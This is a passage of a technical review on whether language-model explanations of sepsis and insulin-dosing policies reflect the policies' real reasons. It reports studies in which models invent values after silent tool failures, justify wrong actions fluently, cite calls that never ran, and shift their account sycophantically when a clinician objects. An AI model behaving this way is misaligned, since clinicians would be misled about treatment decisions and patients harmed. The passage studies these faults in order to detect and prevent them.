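*Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses among no treatment, fluids, vasopressors and both drugs together. To explain a choice, the system locates the patient on a map of patient clusters and combines that position with the chosen treatment to form a search query. It uses the query to retrieve the closest passages from a sepsis knowledge base curated by experts. A language model running on local hardware then writes a rationale from the passages, the patient's state and the treatment. One of the two published examples attributes vasopressor therapy to persistently low blood pressure and raised lactate.

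Those are good clinical reasons for a vasopressor, but they may not be why the system chose one. Besides its policy, the system uses two classifiers that predict treatments from the patient's state. If either classifier gives fluids or a vasopressor a probability above a set threshold, the system recommends whichever of the two has the higher probability and ignores the policy. The prompt Kumar and colleagues describe doesn't indicate whether the system ignored the policy.

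Suppose the policy recommends both fluids and a vasopressor, but a classifier gives fluids a probability of 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6. The system then recommends fluids alone, because the override formula can't return the combination. A clinician who asks why the system left out the vasopressor needs to know about that formula, which no medical passage contains. The language model might write that the blood pressure will probably respond to fluids first, a reasonable-sounding explanation that played no part in the decision.

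The search also favours the recommended treatment, because the query includes it and is therefore likely to find passages about it. A different choice for the same patient would have produced a different search. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* argues that a useful explanation should help distinguish alternatives and show which evidence supports or weakens them. A second search for the main alternative would help, but it wouldn't reveal how the system compared the two.

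The rationale can truthfully report the recommendation, the patient's measurements and what the passages recommend for such a patient, but it has no basis for claiming that the policy made its recommendation because of those measurements. Kumar and colleagues call the rationales clinically sound but don't test whether they match the decisions. They also report a sampling temperature of 4.7, while most systems use a value near 1 or below. A higher temperature makes a language model's word choices more random, so repeated requests might give different reasons for the same decision.

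### A rationale written after the choice

In R-LLMC, the sepsis system of Pei and colleagues, the rationale model starts work only after a numerical network has selected the treatment. They express this separation as a product of two probabilities:

p(a, ρ | x, o, h) = π(a | x, o) × π_rat(ρ | h, a)

Here a is the treatment, ρ is the rationale, x is the current state as numbers, o is the current state as text, and h is the patient's history of at most four observations.

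The probability of the treatment, π(a | x, o), doesn't depend on the rationale ρ, so the rationale can't change the dose. If a single model chose the dose and wrote the rationale, training it to write better explanations could also change its doses, and readers could mistake a fluent justification for evidence that the treatment works.

The rationale model, π_rat(ρ | h, a), generates its text from the history and the treatment, without the estimated values, the disagreement signal or the rejected candidates. If the developers replaced the network with one that ranked treatments by an irrelevant pattern in the data, the rationale model would receive the same input whenever both networks chose the same treatment for the same patient. Its text therefore can't reveal anything about the network except which treatment the network chose. Pei and colleagues say they do not treat the rationale as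 "an account of the computation that produced the action", or as a guarantee that the treatment is correct.

The rationale model learned from 2,464 examples of treatments that clinicians had given, rather than ones the network had chosen. Another language model wrote the original explanations with access to each patient's whole stay, including the outcome. The researchers removed the outcomes, checked statements about the patient against measurements available at the time, and put the evidence into a fixed format with the name, time, value and direction of each measurement. They acknowledge that some hindsight may remain. For example, if the record showed that a patient later went into shock, the explanation might have singled out a slightly raised lactate that would have meant little at the time.

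Pei and colleagues then examined rationales for 1,000 decisions. The rationales mentioned shock more often when lactate was high, and kidney dysfunction more often when creatinine was high. Mentions of respiratory problems and fluid status also tracked the relevant measurements, but clotting problems came up too rarely to test. These patterns are evidence that the rationales reflect the patient's chart. The network takes the same measurements as input, but the test doesn't show which of them affected its ranking.

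An R-LLMC rationale can therefore present certain recorded findings as relevant to the selected dose, which can be enough to expose a bad recommendation. In an illustration of the interface, the system recommends continuing the highest level of fluid although the patient has stable blood pressure, has normal lactate again and has already received a lot of fluid. A hypothetical reviewer lowers the fluid from level 4 to level 1. The reviewer can see that the recommended dose conflicts with the measurements without knowing how the network chose it.

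### A language model that copies the policy and explains itself

A third approach trains a language model to replace the policy. In *Explainable Insulin Pump Control with LLMs for Type 1 Diabetes*, Sarkar (2025) argued that a language model that has learned an expert policy's decisions can also explain its reasoning. The full paper, *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026), describes the system, LLM-T1D, in more detail.

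Sarkar first trained a policy to dose insulin for simulated patients. Software converted each state into a short text record, with entries such as the current glucose, its trend and the amount of insulin still active, and converted the policy's dose into text as well. Two language models with about eight billion parameters each then learned to reproduce the doses by minimising this loss:

L(θ) = −E[ Σ log P_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ]

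In this formula, x is the text record, y is the policy's dose as text, and yᵢ is the i-th piece of that text. The loss falls when the language model gives the policy's dose a higher probability. The loss has no term for the model's explanation, so training never corrects a wrong one. Sarkar attributes the explanations to the language ability the models had before this training.

The language model also doesn't copy the policy exactly. In simulated adults, the better of the two models kept glucose in the healthy range 73.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the original policy, and had fewer dangerous highs and lows, so its doses must sometimes differ from the policy's. An explanation of the model's dose therefore doesn't explain the policy's dose, and it may not faithfully describe the language model's own processing either.

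According to one sample explanation addressed to the patient, the system calculated a dose strong enough to lower glucose without a rapid drop. The original policy could simulate a short period ahead before choosing a dose, but LLM-T1D has no simulator to run when it writes an explanation. The claim that the system calculated the dose's effect therefore has no known basis.

Another explanation justifies giving no insulin by citing a fast downward trend. The input labels the trend as "falling", with a current glucose of 165 and earlier readings of 150, 130 and 200. But the glucose had risen from 130 to 150 to 165 if the earlier readings are listed from newest to oldest, which is the only order that fits another example's description of glucose as "still rising". The paper describes this explanation as "outstanding" in its human evaluation. Evaluators judged over 90% of the explanations for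 100 scenarios to be consistent with the sensor data and with good diabetes teaching, but the evaluation didn't compare the explanations with the original policy's calculations.

A separate safety layer checks every dose, capping the amount of active insulin and blocking extra insulin when glucose is already near the low end and falling fast. This protects the patient from a bad dose, but it acts after the language model has written its text, so the explanation could state 1.5 units when the pump delivers less. Another check flags obvious contradictions, such as a large dose paired with a statement that glucose is falling rapidly, but it can't detect a wrong reason that fits the dose.

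LLM-T1D's explanations can accurately give the glucose readings, the dose the model proposed and the usual medical reasons for such a dose, but not how the original policy weighed those readings. For practical use, Sarkar suggests using a smaller model for dosing and running explanations separately on a phone or similar device, so the explanation might come from a different model than the dose.

### A surrogate's decision path

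In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) give the language model information about how the policy behaves. They first train a decision tree to imitate the policy. The training method, DAgger, collects situations that either the policy or the tree encounters, records what the policy would do in each, and retrains the tree. The tree therefore also learns from situations its own mistakes lead to.

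For each decision, software extracts the path through the decision tree that led to the action. It turns the tests on that path into sentences such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble" and puts them in the prompt with the action, a description of the environment and three worked examples. The prompt also includes a warning that the policy may not be acting optimally, which discourages the language model from inventing a sensible goal for the action.

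The researchers tested this in three games. In the search-and-rescue game, a medic and an engineer explore a grid of 20 rooms, clear rubble and rescue victims. The other games were Pacman and BabyAI, where an agent walks to a red ball among distracting objects. The policies were hand-written rules, not trained networks, so the researchers knew the real purpose of each action. They compared explanations based on the decision path with explanations based on a sample of raw state-action pairs or on no behavioural information.

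GPT-4o ranked the explanations against the known facts. For all four language models that wrote them, the explanations written from the path ranked first most often on nearly every criterion. In one exception, GPT-4's explanations for Pacman ranked as most correct in 40% of cases when it had no behavioural information and in 32% when it had the path.

A human expert also checked GPT-4's explanations in the search-and-rescue game. The most revealing cases were ambiguous ones, in which the same action fits an agent that explores every room first and an agent that clears rubble and rescues victims as it finds them. Each percentage below comes from 20 explanations:

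| Agent's real strategy | Information in the prompt | Strategy correct | Type of goal correct | Exact goal correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Decision path | 90% | 80% | 35% |
| Searching | Raw state-action pairs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Searching | None | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Rescuing | Decision path | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Rescuing | Raw state-action pairs | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Rescuing | None | 70% | 75% | 75% |

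GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent was trying to rescue people, so its explanations were often right for agents with that goal but wrong for others. A language model explaining a sepsis policy could similarly assume that the policy follows treatment guidelines. It would then accurately explain a policy that resembles the guidelines but misdescribe one like Gross's, which seemed to continue or adjust the previous dose.

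The four language models date from 2023, so these scores are out of date. A current model might well work out the agent's strategy from the raw pairs. But a model given no behavioural information couldn't tell which of the two strategies the agent is following, however well it reasoned, because the ambiguous situation and action fit both equally well.

The path is also limited because it contains only the tests behind the current action. When a rescuing agent was about to complete its goal, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly in 40% of cases with the path and 75% with the raw pairs. However, for an agent on a fixed route, GPT-4 correctly predicted 65% of next actions from the raw pairs but never identified why the agent took them.

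Explanations written from the path contained far fewer invented facts. Those written from raw pairs sometimes contained more invented facts than explanations written with no behavioural information, apparently because GPT-4 was more cautious without that information.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a study with 29 participants, mostly university students. They watched an agent in the search-and-rescue game, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with a path-based explanation as with no explanation, an explanation from raw pairs, or the tests on the path listed as plain sentences. Predictions did not differ significantly between path-based explanations and ones written by a human expert.

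Participants preferred the human explanations to the path-based ones but showed no significant preference between path-based explanations and those from raw pairs. In interviews, some said they liked a raw-pair explanation as much or more even though they had noticed that it didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of some other agent. The researchers also asked participants to mark false information and faulty reasoning, but their marks were not significantly related to the invented facts in the explanations (p = 0.61). Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have to prevent such errors and can't rely on readers to catch them.

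Treatment explanations are harder to check than explanations of a game, because readers can't watch the policy's next move to see whether the explanation was right. Clinicians would recognise a false blood pressure more readily than students recognise a false claim about a game, but they would be no better than students at recognising an invented claim about why the policy recommended a dose.

The trees chose the same action as the policy in 75% of cases in BabyAI, 78% in Pacman and 83% to 100% in the search-and-rescue game. The system explains an action only when the tree agrees with the policy, so it would leave about a quarter of BabyAI decisions unexplained. Lan and colleagues found that trees can copy some sepsis policies much more closely, so the method could probably work for treatment recommendations. The explainer could then truthfully report the tree's tests, but not the policy's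 margins or reasons. Zhang and colleagues accept that their explanations may not describe the policy's real decision process, but argue that the explanations need only be faithful enough to be useful.

### Clinical evidence in place of the policy's reasons

A clinician may care less about how the policy arrived at a dose than about whether the dose suits the patient. *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023) found that clinicians often cite research when they check each other's suggestions. Based on this finding, it introduced a tool that uses GPT-3 to present evidence from the literature instead of explaining how the AI works. Qian Yang, who led the study, said in Newswise's *AI tool gains doctors trust by giving advice like a colleague* that it wasn't enough to teach doctors how an AI makes its predictions.

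*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) likewise argues that clinicians don't necessarily need mathematical transparency. It cites studies in which lists of influential features increased users' mental workload without helping them detect errors. For decisions that guidelines largely settle, clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* wanted the AI to confirm their actions rather than offer new information. Unlike a Q-value, a retrieved guideline passage can provide that confirmation.

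Evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined 736 answers that physicians gave before and after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. When the physician was initially wrong and the model was right, the physician switched to the correct answer 64.3% of the time. The study also compared how physicians handled correct and incorrect advice depending on whether they thought a cited source supported it, and calls the result a "grounding-miscalibration effect".

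Medical evidence also can't replace facts about the recommendation. In the running example, a clinician who knew that A and B were nearly tied, and that few similar patients had received A, might reasonably choose B. Even if a passage supporting A were accurate and relevant to the patient, the clinician would not learn from it how close the decision was.

An explainer can have this information and still be unable to change the dose. R-LLMC's protection comes from the order of the steps, not from keeping the values away from the rationale model. If K is the tool record for the completed decision, the rationale model could use it as well:

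p(a, ρ | x, o, h, K) = π(a | x, o) × π_rat(ρ | h, a, K)

Here K contains the Q-values, support and network rankings for every treatment in the patient's state. The software calculates all of these from x, so adding K does not change the probability of any treatment. The rationale could then include the near tie between A and B but could not change the recommendation.

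## How correct tool results still yield misleading explanations

An explainer with access to the policy's values can still mislead, because errors can enter at every step between the policy's numbers and the finished sentence. In the running example, the policy recommends A. An accurate answer to "why A?" would be:

> The policy recommends A, narrowly ahead of B. Their average Q-values are 0.62 and 0.60, and two of the five networks rank B higher. D has a higher average, 0.70, but the support filter removed it because clinicians gave it in only 1% of similar cases, compared with 8% for A and 55% for B.

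The altered versions below each contain one fault. A clinician who had not seen the tool record could easily accept any of them.

### The call that never ran

If the explainer answers without calling a function, it has only the patient's chart and general medical knowledge:

> The policy recommends A because it offers the best balance of benefit and risk for a patient in this condition.

The sentence would fit B equally well. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, measured how often this happens on 1,000 questions from medicine, finance, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Three quarters of the questions needed a tool. For those, the tool returned a value different from the one a language model would probably remember, so an answer from memory was easy to spot. These are the results for five of the 19 models:

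| Language model | Used the result properly | Made no call | Ignored the result | Added invented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Grok-4.3 had the best score of the 19 models. A missing tool call was the most common failure in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. This is a reason to have software run a standard function for every question before the language model writes anything.

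A model may also call the wrong tool, and the tools' names affect how often this happens. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under another name. Four recent strong models picked a wrong or nonexistent tool for 3.9% to 8.6% of requests before the change and 19.6% to 31.4% after it. When models were asked to call a tool without seeing the list, they tended to produce the same names repeatedly, and errors rose when the real list differed from those names. A hospital that names its functions after an in-house project could therefore get worse tool choices than a test with conventional names would suggest.

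Or the explainer calls the right function for the wrong time. If it asks for the four o'clock state instead of the eight o'clock one, the function returns genuine Q-values for a patient who was in a different condition:

> The policy recommends A, well ahead of B. Their average Q-values are 0.71 and 0.52.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested the effect of such a mistake. Software intercepted an agent's first tool call and changed one argument to a wrong but valid value, such as another patient's identifier. The agent could detect the change only from the result. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. A panel of language models found an increase of only 2.5 percentage points for the same answers, because it judged them against a description of the task instead of the correct tool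 output. The agents were mostly models from 2025 or earlier, and the test gave them tool names without their parameters, which partly explains the high error rate even without the change.

### Invented, ignored and accepted results

Suppose the support function finds too few neighbours and returns an empty field for A, but still marks the call as successful. The explainer might fill the gap:

> The policy recommends A, which clinicians commonly gave in similar cases.

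*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) deliberately created this situation. Each question asked for an exact value from a fictional internal system, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin. The model had to call the tool, but the tool never returned a usable value. In 14.1% of responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash either stated a value that the result did not support or gave a false reason for withholding one. Treating missing data as zero also counted toward this figure. An explainer that made this mistake here would report that clinicians never gave A.

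The rate of dishonest answers depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its failure. The model never answered dishonestly under the main prompt when the result carried an error status, but 45.3% of answers were dishonest when the status was "ok" and a placeholder had replaced the value. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also traces the problem to the point when an agent first accepts faulty data without noticing the fault.

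Adding a short instruction reduced the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. The instruction listed what counts as a failure and required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer, which gave it something to write other than a value. But the explanation can still be wrong when the flag is right. Sethi and colleagues saw responses with a correct "FAILED" followed by a false explanation of why the value was missing. For a treatment system, the simplest lesson is that the developer should make the support function return an error when it has no answer. Sethi and colleagues propose this but did not test it.

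An explainer can also receive a correct result and ignore it. If the function returns 0.08 for A, but A is the standard treatment in guidelines, the explainer may still write that clinicians commonly give it. Soni's figures for ignored results suggest that most recent models rarely do this, though a small model that runs on hospital hardware may do it more often.

The opposite error seems to be more common in the same kind of test. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that models that answered 85% to 94% of questions correctly by themselves adopted a corrupted tool result on about half of the questions they had got right. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disturbed each stage of a tool call for seven models, and changes to the tool's output hurt performance most. In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduced tool faults into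 clinical tasks that each agent could otherwise solve, and the agents failed 32.2% to 67.8% of the time.

An explainer is a special case because deferring to the tool is usually correct. If the Q-value of D is 0.70, a faithful explanation has to report 0.70 even when D would be very bad for the patient. But the tool itself may contain a mistake, like the one the developers of the water-tank system found in their measure of influence, and an explainer that defers to it will repeat the error. Training a model to resist bad results can make it resist good ones too. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to decide between their own answer and a tool's. Before training, one of them, Mistral 7B, kept a correct answer against a wrong tool in 10.9% of cases, and afterward it did so in 53.4%. But training also reduced how often it followed a correct tool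 when its own answer was wrong, from 86.0% to 57.9%.

### A number with a new meaning

The ensemble's uncertainty score for this patient is 0.50. An explainer that receives only the score might write:

> The policy recommends A, although there is a 50% chance that it will harm the patient.

The figure correctly measures how much the networks disagree about D, a treatment the filter had already removed. It is not a probability, and it does not concern A. A field called "uncertainty" is easy to misread this way. The mistake would be less likely if the function returned the treatment responsible for the score, along with a one-line definition of the score.

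Attributions are open to a subtler misreading. In the example, the volume of fluid over the previous four hours moved the comparison towards A by 0.04. From this the explainer could produce:

> The policy recommends A because the fluid given over the last four hours has overloaded the patient's circulation.

The function returned the effect of an input on the difference between two Q-values, but the sentence presents that effect as a diagnosis. A clinician who believed it might stop the fluids or order a chest X-ray, even though the patient may have no sign of overload. A safe version would be limited to the finding that the previous fluid volume raised the estimate for A relative to B.

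This explanation would probably pass the tool-use tests above, because the explainer called the right function, used the result, and didn't invent a measurement. However, it made up a mechanism, which is harder to define and count.

### A textbook reason in place of the policy's

Here the explainer takes a fact from the chart and a rule from the guidelines:

> The policy recommends A because the patient's mean blood pressure is 58 mmHg, below the usual target of 65.

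Both numbers are correct, and the reasoning is what a clinician would expect. But in the example's attribution, blood pressure favoured B by 0.02, so the explanation cites an input that counted against the recommendation. An explainer could not detect this without calling the attribution function.

Language models know a lot about sensible treatment, and they tend to assume that a policy is sensible too. Zhang and colleagues found this tendency with their search-and-rescue agents. In an older study of GPT-4o and earlier models, *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) similarly concluded that the models' existing beliefs about the best behaviour limited how well they understood what an agent actually did.

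Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, tried to separate this background knowledge from the evidence in the prompt. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 to explain why reinforcement-learning agents had failed. One task was Lunar Lander, a well-known game in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft between two markers. The models received the last 50 steps before each of 44 crashes, with the position, speed, angle, action and reward at each step. In a second version, the researchers removed every mention of Lunar Lander and reversed the order of the entries in the state to make the same crashes harder to recognise.

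Without the game's identity, GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 gave less correct explanations, but their scores for helpfulness, relevance, coherence and conciseness stayed about the same or rose. DeepSeek-R1 improved on every measure, including correctness. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 had partly relied on memorized information about the game, while DeepSeek-R1's explanations followed the recorded steps more closely.

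The differences were modest, and the reversed state may have been harder to read, which would also lower correctness. GPT-5 scored all the explanations, including its own, and one of the researchers reviewed the scores. The result is still a reason to be cautious about ratings, because the judge found the less accurate explanations no less helpful or coherent. The agents' failures were real events with causes visible in the record, but a patient's chart doesn't show why a policy ranks A above B. An explainer without the right tool could therefore fall back on a remembered answer even more easily.

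Instructions to the language model may reduce the problem. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024) used policies written as equations and told the language model to base its explanations on those equations and the probabilities they gave each action. In preliminary experiments, this brought the explanations closer to the policies' actual choices. The kind of network that produces Q-values for sepsis treatment has no readable equations, so the equivalent instruction would have to refer to the tool results.

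### True sentences that leave something out

An explanation can mislead without a single false statement:

> The policy recommends A, which has the highest average Q-value of the treatments that passed the support filter.

The explanation omits that B is 0.02 behind and that two networks prefer it. A clinician who doesn't know of the near tie will probably think that choosing B means overruling the policy.

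Leaving out the filter causes a different misunderstanding:

> The policy recommends A. Its average Q-value is 0.62, compared with 0.60 for B and 0.41 for C.

The margin is now visible, but the list looks complete, so a reader would assume A is the policy's highest-valued treatment. They would also be unlikely to guess that A only just passed the filter.

An explanation can similarly omit one part of a reward that has several. For the earlier breakdown of the Q-values, "A has the better estimated outcome" would fairly summarize the total but leave out B's higher estimate for survival.

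Instructions to be brief or practical make such omissions more likely. A writer asked for a one-sentence answer "without the technical details" would first cut the filter, the margin and the disagreement between networks.

### Correct figures from a simulator

A digital twin gives the explainer a more attractive kind of evidence than a Q-value, because its output looks like a future chart. With invented predictions for the example, the explainer could write:

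> The policy recommends A because it will raise the mean blood pressure to 72 within four hours, compared with 66 on B.

The twin may well have returned 72 and 66, but the policy didn't consult it.

SepsisAgent, the sepsis system of Wu and colleagues, provides evidence on what language models do with simulated outcomes, although its language model chooses the treatment instead of explaining a policy's choice. Before training the system, they tested three general-purpose models on 725 episodes. Each model worked first alone, then with access to the simulator, and then with the simulator and brief advice from sepsis guidelines. These are two of their off-policy estimates of the return:

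| Language model | Estimate | Alone | With simulator | With simulator and guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Doubly robust | 6.13 | 7.61 | 7.31 |
| | Weighted importance sampling | 6.59 | 6.69 | 5.21 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Doubly robust | 8.17 | 4.05 | 4.49 |
| | Weighted importance sampling | 9.09 | 10.01 | 7.78 |
| o3 | Doubly robust | 8.32 | 8.78 | 9.46 |
| | Weighted importance sampling | 9.17 | 9.98 | 10.27 |

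For Gemini-3-Flash, using the simulator halved one estimate and raised the other. Only o3 gained on both estimates at each step. Some of the inconsistency may come from the estimates, which are unreliable for the reasons given earlier. Some may also come from the models' tendency to favor quick simulated improvements. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model has to learn how to use a simulator, so they trained SepsisAgent to do this, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning inside the simulator.

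A published example of the trained system's reasoning illustrates the problem for explanations. The patient is a 76-year-old man with a mean blood pressure of 69.8 mmHg, a lactate of 2.6 mmol/L and a platelet count of 151 thousand per µL. SepsisAgent simulates three levels of fluid without a vasopressor, and the simulator predicts this state four hours later:

| Fluid | Systolic / diastolic pressure | Mean pressure | Lactate | Platelets | Urine (mL) |
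|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 113 / 61 | 70 | 2.3 | 59 | 56 |
| Medium | 105 / 39 | 81 | 2.8 | 220 | 1,719 |
| Very high | 118 / 63 | 83 | 1.3 | 181 | 679 |

SepsisAgent chooses the very high dose, citing the simulator's predictions of a lactate of 1.3, a mean pressure of 82.6 and a urine output of 679.3 mL. But the simulator's output is hard to believe. It predicts that the platelet count will fall from 151 to 59 in four hours after a small dose of fluid, which the fluid alone would not cause. For the medium dose, it predicts a mean pressure of 81, but the usual formula (diastolic pressure plus a third of the gap to systolic) gives about 61. SepsisAgent mentions neither problem in its written reasoning, and states that all three options keep the mean pressure above 65. A clinician who checked its figures against the tool record would find that they all match.

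### Fluent reasons for wrong actions

In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested directly whether an explainer points out mistakes made by the system it explains. Their agent adjusts electricity generation to demand on the German grid. It uses *active inference*, which means it keeps an explicit probability estimate of its situation and chooses actions that should keep the estimate accurate and lead to its preferred outcomes.

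At each hourly step, a language model received the agent's previous and current estimates, the latest demand reading, the forecast, the gap between supply and demand, and the action. The researchers instructed it to explain the action in one sentence and to focus on practical implications, not the mathematics. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini.

They then selected 20 wrong actions for each model. An action counted as wrong if it moved opposite to the next change in demand and the agent's own planner rated an action in the other direction as better. The prompt presented each action as the agent's deliberate choice but did not describe it as correct.

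| Explainer | Wrong actions it fluently justified | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 of 20 (80%) | 58% to 92% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 of 20 (80%) | 58% to 92% |
| Gemini | 19 of 20 (95%) | 76% to 99% |

The explanations typically described the wrong action as cautious about costs, smoothing out demand, or following the forecast. Raval and colleagues report that the megawatt figures, the direction of the forecast and the statements about uncertainty were all correct. The explainers did not evaluate the action. They also had no planner scores, so "cautious about costs" could not have come from the calculation that selected the action.

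These rates don't transfer to a hospital. Twenty cases per model are too few to compare the models, and all three models are old. The cases come from about eight days of data, and the researchers did not record how they picked them. They also wrote down the exact definition of a wrong action only after running the experiment. A "wrong" action is wrong only in its ranking, since an adjustment of at most 5 megawatts hardly affects a 50,000-megawatt grid. Even on ordinary steps, GPT-4o's explanations scored only 66% and Claude's 78% on a combined measure of quality, so some of the failures might have occurred with any action.

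The prompt is the largest complication. A model asked why an agent did something, and not whether it should have, has arguably done its job by supplying a reason. Raval and colleagues accept this objection but answer that real systems use prompts like theirs. A clinician's question has the same form. In live use, without the filter, the policy in the running example would recommend D, and "why D?" invites:

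> The policy recommends D because it has the highest estimated value, 0.70, well ahead of A at 0.62.

This explanation describes the calculation accurately but omits that the estimate rests on perhaps one recorded case and that the networks' values for D range from 0.20 to 1.20.

Raval and colleagues suggest three remedies but tested none of them. The prompt could ask whether the state justifies the action, or require a comparison with the next-best action. Alternatively, a second model could give an independent explanation, and disagreement between the two explanations would signal a possible error. A test of these remedies would need to count false alarms as well as errors caught, because an explainer that objected to every recommendation would catch all the wrong ones.

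### When the clinician disagrees

Suppose the clinician reads the accurate explanation and replies that B seems safer. The explainer might answer:

> You're right, the policy's estimates point to B. It considers A unreliable because clinicians rarely gave it.

If the clinician had praised A, the same explainer might have called A the clear winner, even though the tool record would have been identical. This tendency to move towards the user's apparent opinion is called *sycophancy*. Raval and colleagues cite research that found it in models of different sizes and after standard training on human preferences. In their own experiment, no user expressed an opinion, so the only pressure to agree came from the wording of the task. Nobody appears to have measured how often a treatment explainer changes its account when a clinician objects.

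The explainer can reasonably agree that B is a sound choice, since the two are nearly tied and clinicians gave B far more often. But it must still report that the policy ranks A first, because the objection didn't change the ranking. The clinician's reason may also be new information. If it is fluid in the lungs on an X-ray, and the policy's state contains no radiology, it would be useful to say that the recommendation could not have directly accounted for the finding. The clinician would not learn this if the explainer agreed too quickly or insisted that the policy had considered the patient's breathing.

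### Stronger models and required citations

One could argue that these faults are temporary, because better language models will call the right tools and requiring a cited tool result for every number will catch the remaining errors.

The first part has some support. In Soni's test, proper use of tools ranged from 47% for the weakest model to 86% for the best, and o3 used the sepsis simulator better than two lighter models did. Stronger models have come out since. But greater capability doesn't reduce every fault equally. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case where a tool reported a physically impossible result as verified, and none of the eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, challenged it. That is a single case about spatial layout, though the simulated blood pressures above call for the same kind of suspicion. In the Lunar Lander study, GPT-5 scored highest overall, but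 its explanations became less correct when the game's name was removed.

Citations make a missing call easier to detect, but a model can invent the citation too. Soni excluded two small models from the main comparison because they never completed a proper tool call, though the software that reads the calls may have been partly responsible in one case. Some of these models' answers still began with "Per" and a tool's name, then gave plausible values. Gurram found that 0% to 42.5% of an agent's records, depending on the model, contained results from calls that never ran. The main cause was test software that let a model write a call and a final answer together, then accepted the answer without running the call. Better software can prevent this and confirm that a cited call exists and returned the cited number.

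The likely effect of both remedies differs from fault to fault:

| Fault | Stronger model | Required citation |
|---|---|---|
| No call, or an invented value | Less frequent | Exposes it, if software checks the record |
| Wrong patient or time | Less frequent | Exposes it only if someone checks the arguments |
| Misread number | Less frequent if the tool defines its output | Number passes the check |
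| Attribution turned into a cause | Untested | Number passes the check |
| Textbook reason | Still lacks the policy's reason if no tool returned it | Chart value passes the check |
| Near tie or filter left out | Untested | Nothing to check |
| Account shifts under pressure | Reported across model sizes | Both accounts can cite correct numbers |

With citations, the explanation based on blood pressure would link the 58 to the patient's chart and the target of 65 to a guideline, and both links would work. But the causal claim, made by the word "because", is false, and no tool result corresponds to it. A more capable model might recognise that it has no attribution and say so, or call the function that returns one. It might also write a more persuasive paragraph about blood pressure. The outcome depends on instructions and training as well as ability, and studies haven't yet established which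 outcome to expect for treatment policies.

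## Checking each statement against the tool record

Software can catch some of these faults before the clinician reads the explanation, because it has both the draft and the tool record. Qin and colleagues' system has no such check. A check would split the draft into single claims, look for a tool result that supports each one, and correct or remove any claim the record doesn't support.

### The steps of the check

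The procedure can be short:

1. Collect the tool results for this patient, time step and policy version. Leave out calls that failed or never ran.
2. Split the draft into single claims, and replace words such as "it" with the thing they refer to.
3. Sort each claim as a value, a comparison, a statement of uncertainty, a cause, or clinical background.
4. Compare each claim with the matching tool result. Use a rule if the claim has a known form, and otherwise an *entailment model*, which judges whether a statement follows from a given text.
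5. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the record.
6. Replace contradicted figures with the logged ones, delete other failed claims about the policy, and label clinical background as background.
7. Look for each required fact, such as the runner-up, and add any missing one in fixed wording.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on the new text. If a claim about the policy still fails, show a fixed template instead.

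Nobody appears to have tested this whole sequence on a treatment policy. The evidence for its parts comes from work on classifier explanations, general tool use and clinical documents.

The five kinds of claim need different comparisons:

| Kind | Example | How to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | "A's average Q-value is 0.62" | Look up that field |
| Comparison | "A is narrowly ahead of B" | Recalculate the difference |
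| Uncertainty | "Two of five networks rank B higher" | Recount from the networks' Q-values |
| Cause | "Previous fluid moved the comparison towards A" | Find the input and its sign in the attribution for A minus B |
| Clinical background | "The usual target is 65 mmHg" | Search guidelines, since no tool returns this |

Each value in a statement has to be checked against the field the statement names, because the same number can appear in more than one field. In the running example, 0.70 is both D's average Q-value and the fifth network's Q-value for A, so a check that only searched for the number would pass the false claim "A's average Q-value is 0.70." *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports that this kind of search, when tried on summaries of basketball games, linked numbers to the right field only 35% to 46% of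 the time.

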